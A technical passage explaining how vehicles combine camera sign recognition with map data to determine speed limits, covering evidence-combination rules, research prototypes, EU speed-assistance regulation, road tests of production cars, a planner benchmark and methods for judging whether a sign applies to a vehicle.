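m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs whose overlap is A] ÷ (1 − k)

k = sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs with no overlap

Suppose the map's masses are 0.7 on 50 and 0.3 on "unknown", and the camera's are 0.8 on 30 and 0.2 on "unknown". These figures are also illustrative. There are four products:

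| | Camera: 30 (0.8) | Camera: unknown (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Map: 50 (0.7) | conflict, 0.56 | 50, 0.14 |
| Map: unknown (0.3) | 30, 0.24 | unknown, 0.06 |

The conflict k is 0.56. The remaining products add up to 0.44, and dividing each by 0.44 gives 0.55 for 30, 0.32 for 50 and 0.14 for "unknown". If the camera had read 50 instead, there would be no conflict, and the result would be 0.94 for 50 and 0.06 for "unknown".

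The rule treats the map and camera alike and assumes they are independent, so it has the same trouble with repeated frames as Bayes' rule. It also has no separate term for the base rate of changed limits. A designer who knows that few limits in the area have changed must express this through the map's masses.

### When the sources conflict strongly

Dividing by 1 − k removes the conflict from the result and scales up whatever is left. If k is close to 1, what is left can be tiny and accidental. Lotfi Zadeh's well-known counterexample to the rule also applies to speed limits. Suppose the map assigns 0.99 to 50 and 0.01 to 80, while the camera assigns 0.99 to 30 and 0.01 to 80. They overlap only on 80, where the product is 0.0001. Dividing by 1 − 0.9999 turns this into a mass of 1, so the car treats 80 as certain even though each source gave it only 1%.

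The size of the numbers hardly matters. If each source puts 0.6 on its own top value and 0.4 on 80, the result is still 80 with certainty. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes a general version of this, in which the output does not depend on the input masses at all. Dividing by a number very close to zero also magnifies a computer's rounding errors, according to *Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules*.

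Nienhüser says software should discard the combined result when the conflict, k, is high. Combining two separate examples from the thesis shows why. In one, the camera's masses are 0.91 on 80, 0.07 on 60 and 0.02 on broader sets. In the other, the car is probably on a residential street with a limit of 30, with a 5% chance that it is on a nearby motorway. The map's masses are 0.7125 on 30, 0.2375 on urban limits up to 50, 0.0375 on 120, and 0.0125 on motorway limits in general. The conflict is about 0.98, yet Dempster's rule still returns 80 as the leading answer, with a mass of 0.50. Almost all of that mass comes from the 0.0125 on motorway limits in general.

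The standard fix is *discounting*, which multiplies each of a source's masses by 1 − α and adds α to "unknown" before the sources are combined. If both sources in the Zadeh example are discounted by 10%, the combined masses become 47% for 50, 47% for 30, 5% for "unknown" and 1% for 80. The car now has two equally supported candidates, which fairly reflects the evidence.

Researchers disagree about how much this proves. The mathematician Rolf Haenni defended Dempster's rule by discounting the sources in Zadeh's example. *DSmT* objects that Zadeh had assumed fully reliable sources, and that a discount chosen after seeing the conflict is arbitrary, since 15% or 22% would be equally justified. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts that careful discounting helps but argues that the rule is still faulty when conflict stays high. For speed limits, Haenni's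 side has the stronger case. No map or camera is fully reliable, so assigning no mass to "unknown" is a mistake in the input. Bayes' rule would also give 80 if the designer assigned probabilities of zero in the same places. The objection to arbitrary discounts still stands, but designers can address it by measuring each source's error rate beforehand.

Other repairs change where the conflict goes. *Toward a combination rule to deal with partial conflict and specificity* (2008) describes two of them. Yager's rule moves all the conflict to "unknown". The rule of Dubois and Prade moves it to the set of limits that are in dispute. A further family, the subject of *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion*, returns each piece of conflict to the limits that caused it, in proportion to their masses. Applied to the earlier example of 0.7 on 50 and 0.8 on 30, the rules give:

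| Rule | 30 | 50 | "30 or 50" | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.55 | 0.32 | – | 0.14 |
| Yager | 0.24 | 0.14 | – | 0.62 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.54 | 0.40 | – | 0.06 |

All four results rank 30 above 50, but they would lead to different behaviour in a car that acts only on a belief above 0.5. The Dubois and Prade result is probably the most useful to a planner, since it rules out 80 without choosing between 30 and 50. *Fusing navigation and vision information with the Transferable Belief Model* (Daniel and Lauffenburger, 2014) uses a different method for a speed limit assistant. The model keeps the conflict as a separate quantity instead of dividing it away, which allows for the possibility that the true answer is not on the list.

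### The prototypes of 2008 to 2011

The early prototypes differed mainly in how they decided what the map was worth.

Bahlmann and colleagues used Bayes' rule with a camera that distinguished 29 classes of German sign, including the signs that end a limit. They set the priors with handwritten rules, because a full table covering every sign, street type and mapped limit would have had 2,784 entries, and they estimated that filling it from data would take hundreds of thousands of labelled road segments. Under the rules, a motorway could have limits from 60 upwards, an urban road up to 60, and a traffic-calming zone up to 30. A sign that matched the map received a weight of 1, and other permitted signs received 0.7.

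In the one worked case, the printed digits sat off-centre on a motorway sign reading 80, and the camera scored 60 at 0.50 and 80 at 0.45. The map listed 80, so 80 got a weight of 1 and 60 got a weight of 0.7. Multiplying the scores by these weights gave 0.35 for 60 and 0.45 for 80, which corrected the error. The map changed the result only because the camera's two scores were close. With these weights, the camera's reading overrides the map if it scores more than about 1.4 times as high as the map's value. The 24-to-1 prior in the opening example takes much stronger evidence to overturn.

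The rules were far stricter about limits above the mapped one, giving them a prior of zero on the assumption that the true limit is never higher. Under Bayes' rule, no camera evidence can raise a prior of zero, so if an authority raised a limit from 50 to 60, the car would reject the new sign until somebody updated the map. The researchers tuned the weights by hand and left a quantitative test to later work. They also noticed that the camera sees a sign before the car reaches the stretch of road it governs, so the software must look up the next map segment or wait a few seconds before comparing the sign with the map.

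Lauffenburger, Bradai and colleagues, in *Navigation and Speed Signs Recognition Fusion for Enhanced Vehicle Location*, tried evidence theory in a Valeo test car the same year. Their software rated the map on six criteria: confidence in the car's position, the accuracy of the digitised road, the road's class, its type, the driving situation, and whether route guidance was on. It used a weighted average of these ratings to score the mapped speed limit and alternatives that might apply if the map was wrong. The camera supplied the limit it had read, along with the recognition software's confidence in that reading. The software also assigned a share of belief to "unknown", which grew with time to allow for a wrong detection.

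They reported one conflict in detail. The car was on a motorway with a 110 sign, but a map attribute marked the area as urban, and the map-based limit was 50. The six criteria gave 50 a score of 0.74 and 70 a score of 0.83, so the support for 50 was weak. The map-based belief in 50 was 0.5, with 0.35 assigned to "unknown", while the camera-based belief in 110 was 0.81. The initial conflict was 0.855. The combined belief in 110 was 0.72, above the 0.6 that the software required, so it correctly accepted 110. But if the car had been on a town street beside the motorway, with the 110 sign in view, similar numbers could have led to a dangerous false acceptance.

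Nienhüser's prototype, first published in 2009, adjusted the masses to the circumstances. The map's starting confidence was 0.75. At roadworks or under electronic signs, the software moved more of the map's mass to "unknown", and in fog or poor light it did the same with the camera's mass. In the earlier example, moving another 0.4 of the map's mass to "unknown" at roadworks raises the combined belief in the 30 sign from 0.55 to 0.74. This is better than choosing a discount after the conflict appears, because the software has an independent reason for the discount. But the method depends on recognising roadworks correctly. If the camera mistakes a parked lorry and some cones for roadworks, the software will give a stray sign too much weight.

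A group in Paris worked on motorway exits, where a camera often reads a sign correctly but the sign applies to another lane. *Traffic Sign Recognition and fusion with navigation* proposed using the car's indicator, steering angle and speed as extra evidence. In *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography*, Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues found a case that no weighing of map against camera could solve. A car takes an exit with a limit of 50, but its camera sees an 80 sign on the left, meant for the main road, and its navigation system still places it on that road, where the limit is 80. Since both sources give 80, the conflict between them is zero and the combined belief in the wrong limit is high.

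The solution was a set of logical rules that used lane markings as a third source of evidence. While the car is on the main road, the software ignores any sign whose plate marks it as applying to the exit. Once the car has crossed the marking into the exit lane, the software accepts only signs that lower the limit. If the last accepted limit becomes too old and no nearby road could be confused with the current one, the software goes back to using the map's limit. The rules worked in several typical problem situations in the test car. The exit-lane rule would wrongly reject a sign that raised the limit on a long slip road, but this error would only make the car drive too slowly.

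Puthon, Nashashibi and Bradai (2011), in *A complete system to determine the speed limit*, put these pieces together and measured the result. Four criteria set the reliability of the navigation system, and the software discounted the map accordingly. Another five set the support for each limit, including the type of road, whether the area was urban and whether the database held a limit at all. The camera's mass grew with the number of successive frames that showed the sign, which carries the risk of counting one mistake many times. The tests covered four routes totalling 264 km, one of them driven in both sunny and cloudy weather. The figures show the share of distance with the correct limit:

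| Route | Map alone | Combined, first version | Combined, with plates and lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 67% | 86% |
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| 3 | 69% | 60% | 74% |
| 4, sunny | 65% | 56% | 84% |
| 4, cloudy | 27% | – | 87% |

The first version of the combined system did worse than the map alone on every route where both had results, because it used signs that the camera read correctly but that applied to exit lanes. Once the software could recognise arrow plates and lane markings, the combined system matched or beat the map everywhere. The formula for combining the two sources had not changed, so the gain came from checking whether a sign applied to the car before giving it any weight.

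On the cloudy drive, the map alone was right for 27% of the distance and the camera alone for 17%, yet the combination was right for 87%. This result is harder to explain, because even if the two were never right at the same time, they would account for only 44%. Puthon and colleagues attribute it to robustness when one sensor fails, but here both did badly. Their software also kept earlier limits in memory to filter out implausible changes, which may account for some of the difference.

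In *Fusion of Map Matching And Traffic Sign Recognition*, Peker, Tosun and colleagues (2014) later added a detector for reflective surfaces to a monochrome camera and a digital map. Road signs usually have a reflective coating and most printed advertisements do not, so such a detector could provide evidence that neither the camera image nor the map contains.

### A comparison over 15,000 km

The prototypes were tested on a few hundred kilometres at most, or on single examples. A much larger comparison, which Nienhüser attributes to Jamshidi, Lukaszewicz and colleagues (2011), covered more than 15,000 km in five European countries. They recorded the true limit and compared it with the map, the camera and five methods of combining them. Four were priority rules, which use one source when certain conditions hold and the other when they don't. The fifth was classical Dempster–Shafer combination.

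The study scored each method by the share of driving distance for which it gave the correct limit, and found that combining the sources increased that share significantly. Nienhüser cites the study for the figure that only about 70 to 75% of limits in German maps were correct, which left the camera a good deal to correct. The camera could not supply implicit limits. Much of the benefit of combining can therefore come from using each source to fill the other's gaps, which a simple priority rule can do without belief masses. Carmakers had a practical reason to consider such rules, because an engineer can state in advance what the car will display in every case.

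Scoring by distance also gives more weight to errors that cover long stretches of road. A wrong limit along 30 km of motorway counts a hundred times as much as one along 300 metres outside a school, though the second may be more dangerous. A method that always prefers the map could score well on long roads with stable limits and still miss most temporary signs. Euro NCAP partly corrects for this by counting events, so a short zone counts as one change of limit regardless of its length.

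## What production cars do when sign and map disagree

When the camera and the map disagree, carmakers can use a simple priority rule instead of calculating probabilities. Four basic versions of this rule appear in published designs, and a real car may mix them.

A camera-first rule uses the last sign the car accepted and turns to the map only to fill gaps. The Paris prototype came close to this, because it went back to the map once the last accepted limit was too old. A map-first rule uses the stored limit wherever there is one. An automated vehicle that takes its limits from an HD map does this by default. A most-recent rule uses the newest information. In HERE's design, for example, a limit learned from recent sightings takes priority over the surveyed one, and a car could apply the same idea by using whichever of its two values changed last. A most-restrictive rule uses the lower limit.

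The table shows the limit that each rule would give on a road where the map lists 50.

| Situation | True limit | Camera first | Map first | Most recent | Most restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 30 sign | 30 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| New 70 sign after the authority raised the limit | 70 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 30 sign that belongs to a side street | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 80 on the back of a lorry | 50 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
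| Car passes an 80 sign, then enters a town and misses the town sign | 50 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

None of the rules gets all five right. The most-restrictive rule never gives a limit that is too high in these examples, but it rejects every increase and accepts every stray low sign. Only the map-first rule rejects the side street's 30, but it also rejects the real new 30 because it ignores the camera where the map has an entry. Which rule makes the fewest mistakes depends on how common each situation is, which the 15,000 km comparison of priority rules measured only by distance.

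Public descriptions of a car may not show which of the four rules it uses. Euro NCAP describes the MG ZS Hybrid as combining map limits with live camera readings to handle fixed, variable and temporary signs, but a car using any of the four rules could fit that description.

### A design in which signs can only lower the limit

The patent application *Handling Unmapped Speed Limit Signs* (2024) describes in detail a most-restrictive rule for automated vehicles with an HD map. It contains no test results and does not show that any vehicle on the road uses this rule.

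The vehicle detects signs with cameras and lidar (a laser scanner) and tracks each one over time. The tracker keeps a probability for every type of sign and treats each number as a separate type, so it compares "35 mph" with "40 mph" in the same way as "stop" with "yield". The vehicle then counts a sign as mapped if the map has one with the same number, in about the same position and facing the same way. Any other sign is unmapped, even if the map has a sign with a different number at that spot. The software therefore treats a changed sign and a misread one the same way. For example, if the camera misreads a mapped 45 mph sign as 35 mph, the vehicle treats it as an unmapped 35 mph sign.

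The software discards signs that match a list of known false detections, such as a picture of a traffic sign on a billboard. Map analysts or remote assistance staff identify these false detections, and a server sends the list to the other vehicles. A billboard gets onto the list only after vehicles have reported it several times, so the list cannot help the first vehicles that pass the billboard.

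The next step is to work out which lanes the sign governs. The map divides each lane into short segments, and the software picks the nearest one that fits. The sign must face the traffic in that lane to within a tolerance, for example 30 degrees, and must be close to it, for example within one metre. (The application measures this distance from the "median" of the segment. If that means the centre line, one metre would exclude almost every roadside sign, because the edge of a typical lane is already about 1.75 metres from its centre.)

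From that segment, the software searches forward through connected lanes and sideways into neighbouring lanes with the same direction of travel, but it skips lanes that turn off at a junction. The search can stop after a set distance or a set number of junctions because, according to the application, another speed limit sign usually follows a junction for drivers who have just turned onto the road.

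In the worked example, a vehicle detects an unmapped 35 mph sign on a road with two lanes in each direction, three junctions and a mapped limit of 45 mph. The software lowers the limit to 35 in the two lanes that face the sign, from the sign to a point between the second and third junctions. This stretch has ten segments, five in each lane. The oncoming lanes and the rest of the road stay at 45. If a mapped 45 sign stands two segments beyond the 35 sign, the software lowers the limit only in the four segments between the signs, two in each lane.

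The software uses the number on an unmapped sign only if it is lower than the limit in the original map. The application gives little argument for this beyond stating that such signs may slow the vehicle but not speed it up, presumably because driving too fast is the more dangerous mistake. Because the software compares the sign with the original map rather than with the vehicle's current limit, a temporary 25 sign followed by a temporary 35 sign at roadworks on a 45 road would slow the vehicle to 25 and then let it speed up to 35. But a permanent increase in the limit has no effect until somebody updates the map, as in the prototype by Bahlmann and colleagues.

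The design also favours the lower limit when the reading is uncertain. From a distance, the vehicle can often recognise a speed limit sign before it can read the number. If 25, 30 and 35 are about equally likely, it slows to 25 or, in another version, to 10–20 mph below the mapped limit.

Returning to the higher limit takes stronger evidence. A mapped 45 sign ends the reduction only if the vehicle classifies it as a speed limit sign and reads the number as 45, both with high confidence. The ratio of 45's probability to that of the next most likely number must also exceed a set threshold. If the vehicle gives 45 a probability of 0.50 and 35 a probability of 0.45, the ratio is only about 1.1, and the vehicle would probably keep the lower limit.

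The reduction also ends if the vehicle turns off the road or reaches another unmapped speed limit sign. Designers can end it after a set distance or number of junctions, but in one version the vehicle continues at the lower limit indefinitely. In that version, a stray 25 sign could slow the vehicle for miles if a lorry hides the next mapped sign.

The software writes the reduced limit into a temporary layer of the map, which the rest of the vehicle's software then uses, including the module that predicts what other road users will do. A false limit of 35 would therefore slow the vehicle and might also make it expect nearby drivers to slow down. The vehicle logs each unmapped sign, and an analyst can later decide whether the sign is permanent and belongs in the map.

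### What EU law requires of speed assistance

Awan reports that intelligent speed assistance has been mandatory in new cars in the EU since July 2024. The European Commission's technical regulation requires the car to display the speed limit and either warn a driver who exceeds it or hold the speed down.

Under the regulation, manufacturers can largely choose how a car obtains the speed limit. The car may observe signs, receive signals from roadside infrastructure, use map data, or combine these sources. A camera is not strictly required, because the regulation allows "other effective methods" of recognising signs. The regulation also mentions real-time information from other vehicles as one way to learn of temporary signs.

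To meet the accuracy threshold, the car must determine the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance of a test drive, and for at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types: urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways or dual carriageways. The drive covers 400 km of public road, with at least a quarter of the distance on each road type and at least 15% in darkness. The testers may stop after 300 km if the score has settled. The manufacturer, the testing organisation and the approval authority agree on an outline of the route beforehand.

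A car can therefore pass while displaying the wrong limit for 40 of the 400 km. If the route includes 100 km of urban roads, up to 20 of those 40 km can be on them. The threshold applies only where signs are undamaged and uncovered and the weather is clear enough to see them. Where a limit depends on the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer, the car may assume the most common condition.

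The requirements for determining the limit do not specify which source takes precedence when sources disagree, but one of the tests rules out always preferring the map. The testers put up at least three signs showing different speed limits, in positions missing from the car's map. On a public road, these must differ from the signs normally there. The car must display each sign's limit within two seconds of passing it. The regulation gives temporary signs at roadworks as the reason for the test. A car that always preferred its map would show the old limit and fail. A car that always chose the lower limit would pass if every test sign lowered the limit, but fail if one raised it.

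This test checks only whether the car wrongly rejects a sign. Every sign is genuine, undamaged, correctly placed and meant for the car, and the testers avoid having several signs in view at once. No corresponding test uses a sign that the car should ignore, such as one on a slip road or on the back of a lorry. Wrongly accepting such a sign can lower the score on the 400 km drive, but only in proportion to the distance over which the error lasts. A manufacturer that wants to be sure of approval therefore has a reason to favour the camera.

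The driver must be able to override the speed control by pressing the accelerator harder, and can switch the whole system off, although it comes back on the next time the car starts. The regulation also limits how strongly the car can react. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h accepts a false 30 sign. If the car only gives warnings, a light flashes within 1.5 seconds of the displayed limit changing, followed after about three seconds by a sound or a vibrating pedal, and the sound may last no more than five seconds. If the car controls its speed, it may slow by at most 3 metres per second squared, so it would take almost two seconds to go from 50 to 30.

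In certain circumstances, when a car has no speed limit from its sources, the regulation also allows it to display an assumed limit with a question mark to show that it is unsure. This does not extend to ordinary disagreements between camera and map, although a question mark would be appropriate there too.

The system must stay accurate for at least 14 years after the car's manufacture. Manufacturers must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years, and may charge a reasonable fee after that. A map can therefore be a year out of date and still comply with the regulation.

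### Thatcham's test of three cars

Thatcham Research measured how approved systems perform on British roads. Its engineers scored three cars by distance, as the EU test does, and also at each change of speed limit. They ignored delays of up to two seconds. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* gives the results for the best and worst cars:

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by change of limit |
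|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

Measured by distance, both cars would meet the EU threshold, though the MG only narrowly. The MG made errors at about one in four speed limit changes, but it showed the wrong limit for only 8.7% of the distance.

The two columns together give a rough idea of how long the errors lasted. The MG was wrong at 25.7% of changes but for only 8.7% of the distance, which suggests that a typical error covered about a third of the average distance between changes. For the BMW, it was about a sixth. Either the errors were mostly in short zones, or the cars corrected themselves partway through.

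The published results do not separate camera errors from map errors, but the illegal limits mentioned earlier give some indication of which source a car used. A British map should contain no limit above 70 mph, and a car following a most-restrictive rule would not have replaced a mapped 70 with a camera reading of 100. So a car that displayed 100 probably gave the camera priority or had no mapped limit for that stretch. The illegally low readings are less informative, because a car following a most-restrictive rule would display them too.

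Three cars are a small sample, although Thatcham estimates that their systems represent 10% of those in new cars. Euro NCAP had already rated the speed assistance in the MG and the BMW i5 as "adequate", basing the i5's rating on the BMW 5 Series. Thatcham wants regulators to add to the approval test a score for each change of speed limit. The score alone would not show which source was at fault, and engineers need to know that before changing the priority rule.

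### Tesla's supervised system in Belgium

The cars in Thatcham's test displayed wrong speed limits. In a test in Belgium, a car recognised the right sign but displayed a different limit. Johanna.be, an advocacy group for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove about 400 km over three days in July 2026 with Tesla's FSD Supervised. The system can steer, accelerate and brake by itself, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

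A Belgian safety group found that Tesla's supervised self-driving system exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches it tested around Brussels, with an average speed of 44 km/h, according to the Reuters report *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026). The car's screen showed that it had recognised the 30 km/h signs at the roadside, but often displayed 50 as the current limit. The group also found that the car was cautious around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them, but did not think this made up for the speeding.

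The car seems to have read the signs correctly, despite the headline, and made the error afterwards. This would happen if the software gave the map priority over signs and the map was outdated, or if it assumed a limit of 50 on any urban road. The software may also have accepted the 30 but dropped it too early. The sign at the entrance to a 30 zone applies to all the streets inside, so a car that cancels a sign's limit when it turns a corner, as the patent application proposes, would go back to 50 while still in the zone. The published findings do not show which explanation is right.

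The average of 44 km/h is also consistent with the car using a limit of either 30 or 50. At the time, the software could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which would allow 45 km/h in a 30 zone. In November, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the margin to 10%, as Afonso reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). In a 30 zone, the car may now drive at up to 33 km/h if it uses the right limit, but still up to 55 if it wrongly uses 50.

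Tesla did not respond to Reuters. Earlier in September, the company had released a study that found cars using the system do not speed excessively and drive at the speed of surrounding traffic. That is compatible with Johanna.be's result if other drivers also do 44 in a 30 zone, but the study doesn't address the complaint that the display was wrong. Tesla's other published evidence is mainly about collisions. *Article 39*, a page supporting its application for EU approval, compares collision rates by road type. Tesla acknowledges there that the fleet-wide studies do not control for factors such as traffic density, weather or construction zones.

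RDW, which had approved the system in April, told Reuters that it would consider Johanna.be's report as part of its monitoring, and that any conclusion would require a thorough evaluation of all relevant information. RDW's tests included more than 1,000 runs, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. In a separate statement, RDW stressed that a car with the system is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which approved the system for Belgium, made the same point and called the system "a learning system" that adapts over time.

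Making the driver responsible is a weaker safeguard when the display is wrong. A driver who missed the 30 sign would check the screen for the limit and see 50. Johanna.be compared this to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50.

The system's future in the rest of the EU is undecided. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, asked the Commission and member states to reject two of the system's speed functions. ETSC objects in particular to the one that lets the car exceed the limit by a set margin (*Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules*, 2026). Member states may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), which also gives the system's new name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

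### Planners that learn to drive from examples

Software that learned to drive from examples may have no explicit rule for whether the sign or the map takes priority. Its planner responds to signs only as far as its training taught it to. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such planners obey signs in simulation. It gives them a structured description of the scene rather than camera images, so it does not cover misread signs or test a complete end-to-end system.

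The benchmark covers 34 signs from the Russian traffic code that impose a definite rule, including speed limits, no-entry signs, detours and pedestrian crossings. It omits warning signs and restrictions that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles. Most of these rules also exist in other countries, ranging from 84% in France to 100% in Turkey.

Smirnova and colleagues grouped the signs into 29 types of scenario and placed them on road layouts taken from maps of Moscow. They designed the scenes so that obeying the sign requires a decision. In a no-entry scene, for example, the forbidden street is the shortest way to the destination. At a junction where the vehicle must give way, other cars arrive just as it does.

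The tests run in closed loop, meaning the planner drives the simulated car and each action changes what happens next. An automatic checker records any violation of the sign. A run counts as a success only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination, because a car that crashes before the turn has not shown that it would have obeyed. The overall score is the average success rate over the 29 scenario types, with 200 test scenes for each.

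The 17 planners are eight standard ones, a version of each with handwritten rules for the signs, and one that Smirnova and colleagues retrained. Five of the standard planners are variants of IDM, a formula that keeps a safe distance from the car in front. PPO and CaRL learned by trial and error, and PlanT-2 learned by imitating expert driving. The table gives success rates for some of the planners and how often each reached its destination, whether or not it obeyed the sign.

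| Planner | Reached destination | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 66.4% | 14.6% | 26.6% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| CaRL | 73.7% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2 | 56.1% | 5.8% | 29.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2, retrained | 74.8% | 57.2% | 96.2% | 90.8% | 58.4% | 72.3% |
| CaRL with handwritten rules | 81.3% | 80.6% | 95.2% | 87.9% | 68.5% | 80.0% |

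All eight standard planners scored between 2.9% and 9.0%. They had no explicit access to the traffic rules, and the scenes were built so that ordinary driving would break those rules. The low scores therefore do not mean that the planners weighed a sign against other knowledge and rejected it. Ordinary measures of driving can hide rule-breaking. CaRL, for example, reached its destination more often than any other standard planner but had the lowest success rate of all.

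To retrain PlanT-2, Smirnova and colleagues added the signs to its input, plus a memory of the sign currently in force and its number. This made the network only 0.4% larger. They trained it on about 29,000 successful drives by the planners with handwritten rules. The retrained planner broke the sign's rule in only 3.4% of test runs. In most of its remaining failures, it obeyed the sign but crashed, left the road or otherwise failed to arrive.

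Smirnova and colleagues also checked that the improvement came from the signs and not just from extra training. They reran 580 scenes with each sign replaced by an anonymous object, and the success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. In the speed scenes, it fell from 96.3% to 17.5%. But at pedestrian crossings the planner still followed the rule every time, because the road markings and pedestrians gave it enough information.

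The handwritten rules still gave the best overall result, and an engineer can inspect them. The two approaches can also be combined. The retrained planner stores the current limit as a single number, so a designer could use any of the four priority rules to choose that number before passing it to the planner.

Retraining taught the planner something like a rule that signs take priority over the route. In the training scenes with restricted directions, the planned route led into the forbidden street, but the car in the expert drive obeyed the sign. Every sign in the benchmark is genuine and applies to the car, so the planner never saw an example in which it should ignore a sign, and the benchmark would not show whether it obeys a false one.

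## Telling whether a sign is real and applies to this vehicle

Every sign in TrafficSignBench applied to the simulated car, but on real roads a car passes many signs that it can read correctly and should not obey. A stop sign may be part of an advertisement, a traffic light may be cargo on a truck, and a speed limit may be for the exit lane or for heavy vehicles only. These signs can mislead a car even if nobody has altered or faked them.

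### Correct readings, wrong conclusions

In 2021 a Tesla Model 3 using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, kept braking hard on the same stretch of road. Futurism reported that the cause was a stop sign printed on a billboard. According to Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder*, the billboard reminded drivers to stop for school buses, so its message applied only when a bus had stopped. Stop signs usually stand at junctions, so a map that shows no junction nearby is a reason to doubt a detected stop sign.

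An ordinary misreading is easier to fix than confusion between a real sign and a picture of one. A press report in the AI Incident Database describes a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and began to slow on a 40 mph road. Tesla fixed that error with a software update, which was possible because the two signs look different. A good picture of a stop sign looks just like a real one, so the car has to use the surroundings to tell them apart.

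Another Tesla, driving at speed on a highway, displayed a constant stream of traffic lights (the AI Incident Database's *Incident 533*). The lights were on the back of a truck ahead and were switched off. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* notes that the car never seemed to brake as it would for a red light. The software may have assumed that traffic lights stand still, and so drawn each new detection as another fixed light for the car to drive past. The same assumption could have exposed the error if the software had used it as a plausibility check, as with the 80 on the back of a lorry.

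Some real traffic signs are carried by people or attached to vehicles. In 2024 Jason Carr, a video maker in Arizona, stood near the edge of a road in a T-shirt with a stop sign on it, and driverless Waymo cars stopped for him (OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024)). CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* adds that a car drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. Some commenters thought the cars were only stopping for a pedestrian, so he repeated the test from the footpath. According to Carscoops, Carr suggested that the software might have taken him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. If so, a rule to ignore any stop sign carried by a person would fix the T-shirt error but also make the car drive past real road workers holding stop signs. Similarly, a rule to ignore signs attached to vehicles would make it drive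 past the stop arm of a school bus.

### Tying a sign to a road

The geometry of a scene gives more reliable evidence. A sign usually stands close to the road it governs and faces its traffic. *Navigational Rule Derivation* (Galaktionov, Luaces and Places, 2016) uses this in an algorithm that works out which streets each sign affects. Mapmakers already had lists of detected signs but had to do this step by hand.

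The algorithm simulates a drive through the street network. At each junction it collects the no-entry and one-way signs within 15 metres, and along each street it collects the turn signs within 10 metres. It discards any sign turned more than 80 degrees away from the simulated driver. It then scores each remaining sign against every street leaving the junction. For a no-entry sign, the score is 90 minus the angle in degrees between the directions of the sign and the street, as seen from the junction. If the street lies more than 10 degrees to the right of the sign, the algorithm subtracts another 30, because in Spain a sign normally stands on the right-hand side of its own street.

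Suppose one street lies 25 degrees to the left of a no-entry sign and another lies 15 degrees to the right. The left-hand street scores 65 and the right-hand one scores 45, so the algorithm assigns the sign to the left-hand street even though the right-hand street is closer in angle. If no street scores above zero, the algorithm creates no rule from the sign.

In the old town of Ávila, 31 of the 35 one-way rules and 31 of the 32 turn restrictions that the algorithm produced were correct. The old town suited the method because its streets have at most one lane in each direction and no bridges or tunnels. Galaktionov and colleagues assumed that buildings never block the view of a sign. The results don't show how many real restrictions the algorithm missed.

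### From the road to the lane

Cars need to make a similar decision, often on roads with several lanes. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chipmaker Qualcomm that combines a camera with lidar. After finding a sign, the software estimates how much of it is hidden and whether it is readable, part of a larger panel, and relevant to the car.

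To judge relevance, the software uses lane geometry from a map to check whether the sign is in or near the drivable area. It ignores signs more than 100 metres away, although it can detect them at up to 200 metres. At 108 km/h, 100 metres gives the car about 3.3 seconds to react. It also discards signs that face away, which lidar helps identify because the reflective front of a sign returns a much stronger signal than the back. Finally, a classifier checks whether the sign's content, such as a limit for one lane, applies to the car's current path.

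Lazar and colleagues tested two versions of the geometric check. The simpler one accepts any sign within 5 metres of a lane. The other also requires the sign to be inside a polygon drawn from the lanes. The polygon presumably extends past the edge of the road, since most signs stand there. A common way to check whether a sign is inside a polygon is to draw a straight line outward from the sign and count how often it crosses the boundary. An odd number means the sign is inside.

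| Rule | Relevant signs accepted | Irrelevant signs rejected | Accepted signs that were relevant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 m of a lane | 89% | 62% | 54% | 71% |
| Within 5 m and inside the polygon | 89% | 67% | 64% | 76% |

The polygon removed some false acceptances without adding false rejections. A sign on a parallel service road, for example, can be within 5 metres of the main road but outside its polygon.

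The rise from 54% to 64% probably overstates the gain, because the published rates are consistent only if about a third of the signs were relevant in the first test and about 40% in the second. With the same proportion of relevant signs in both tests, the figure would have risen from 54% to only 57–58%. The share of irrelevant signs rejected does not depend on that proportion, and it rose by five percentage points. Even with the polygon, the check accepted a third of the irrelevant signs and rejected about one in nine of the relevant ones.

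By comparison, the complete system missed only 0.49% of signs in more than 2,500 hours of manually checked driving data, but 26% in a selection of difficult scenes. Working out which signs matter therefore seems much harder than finding them.

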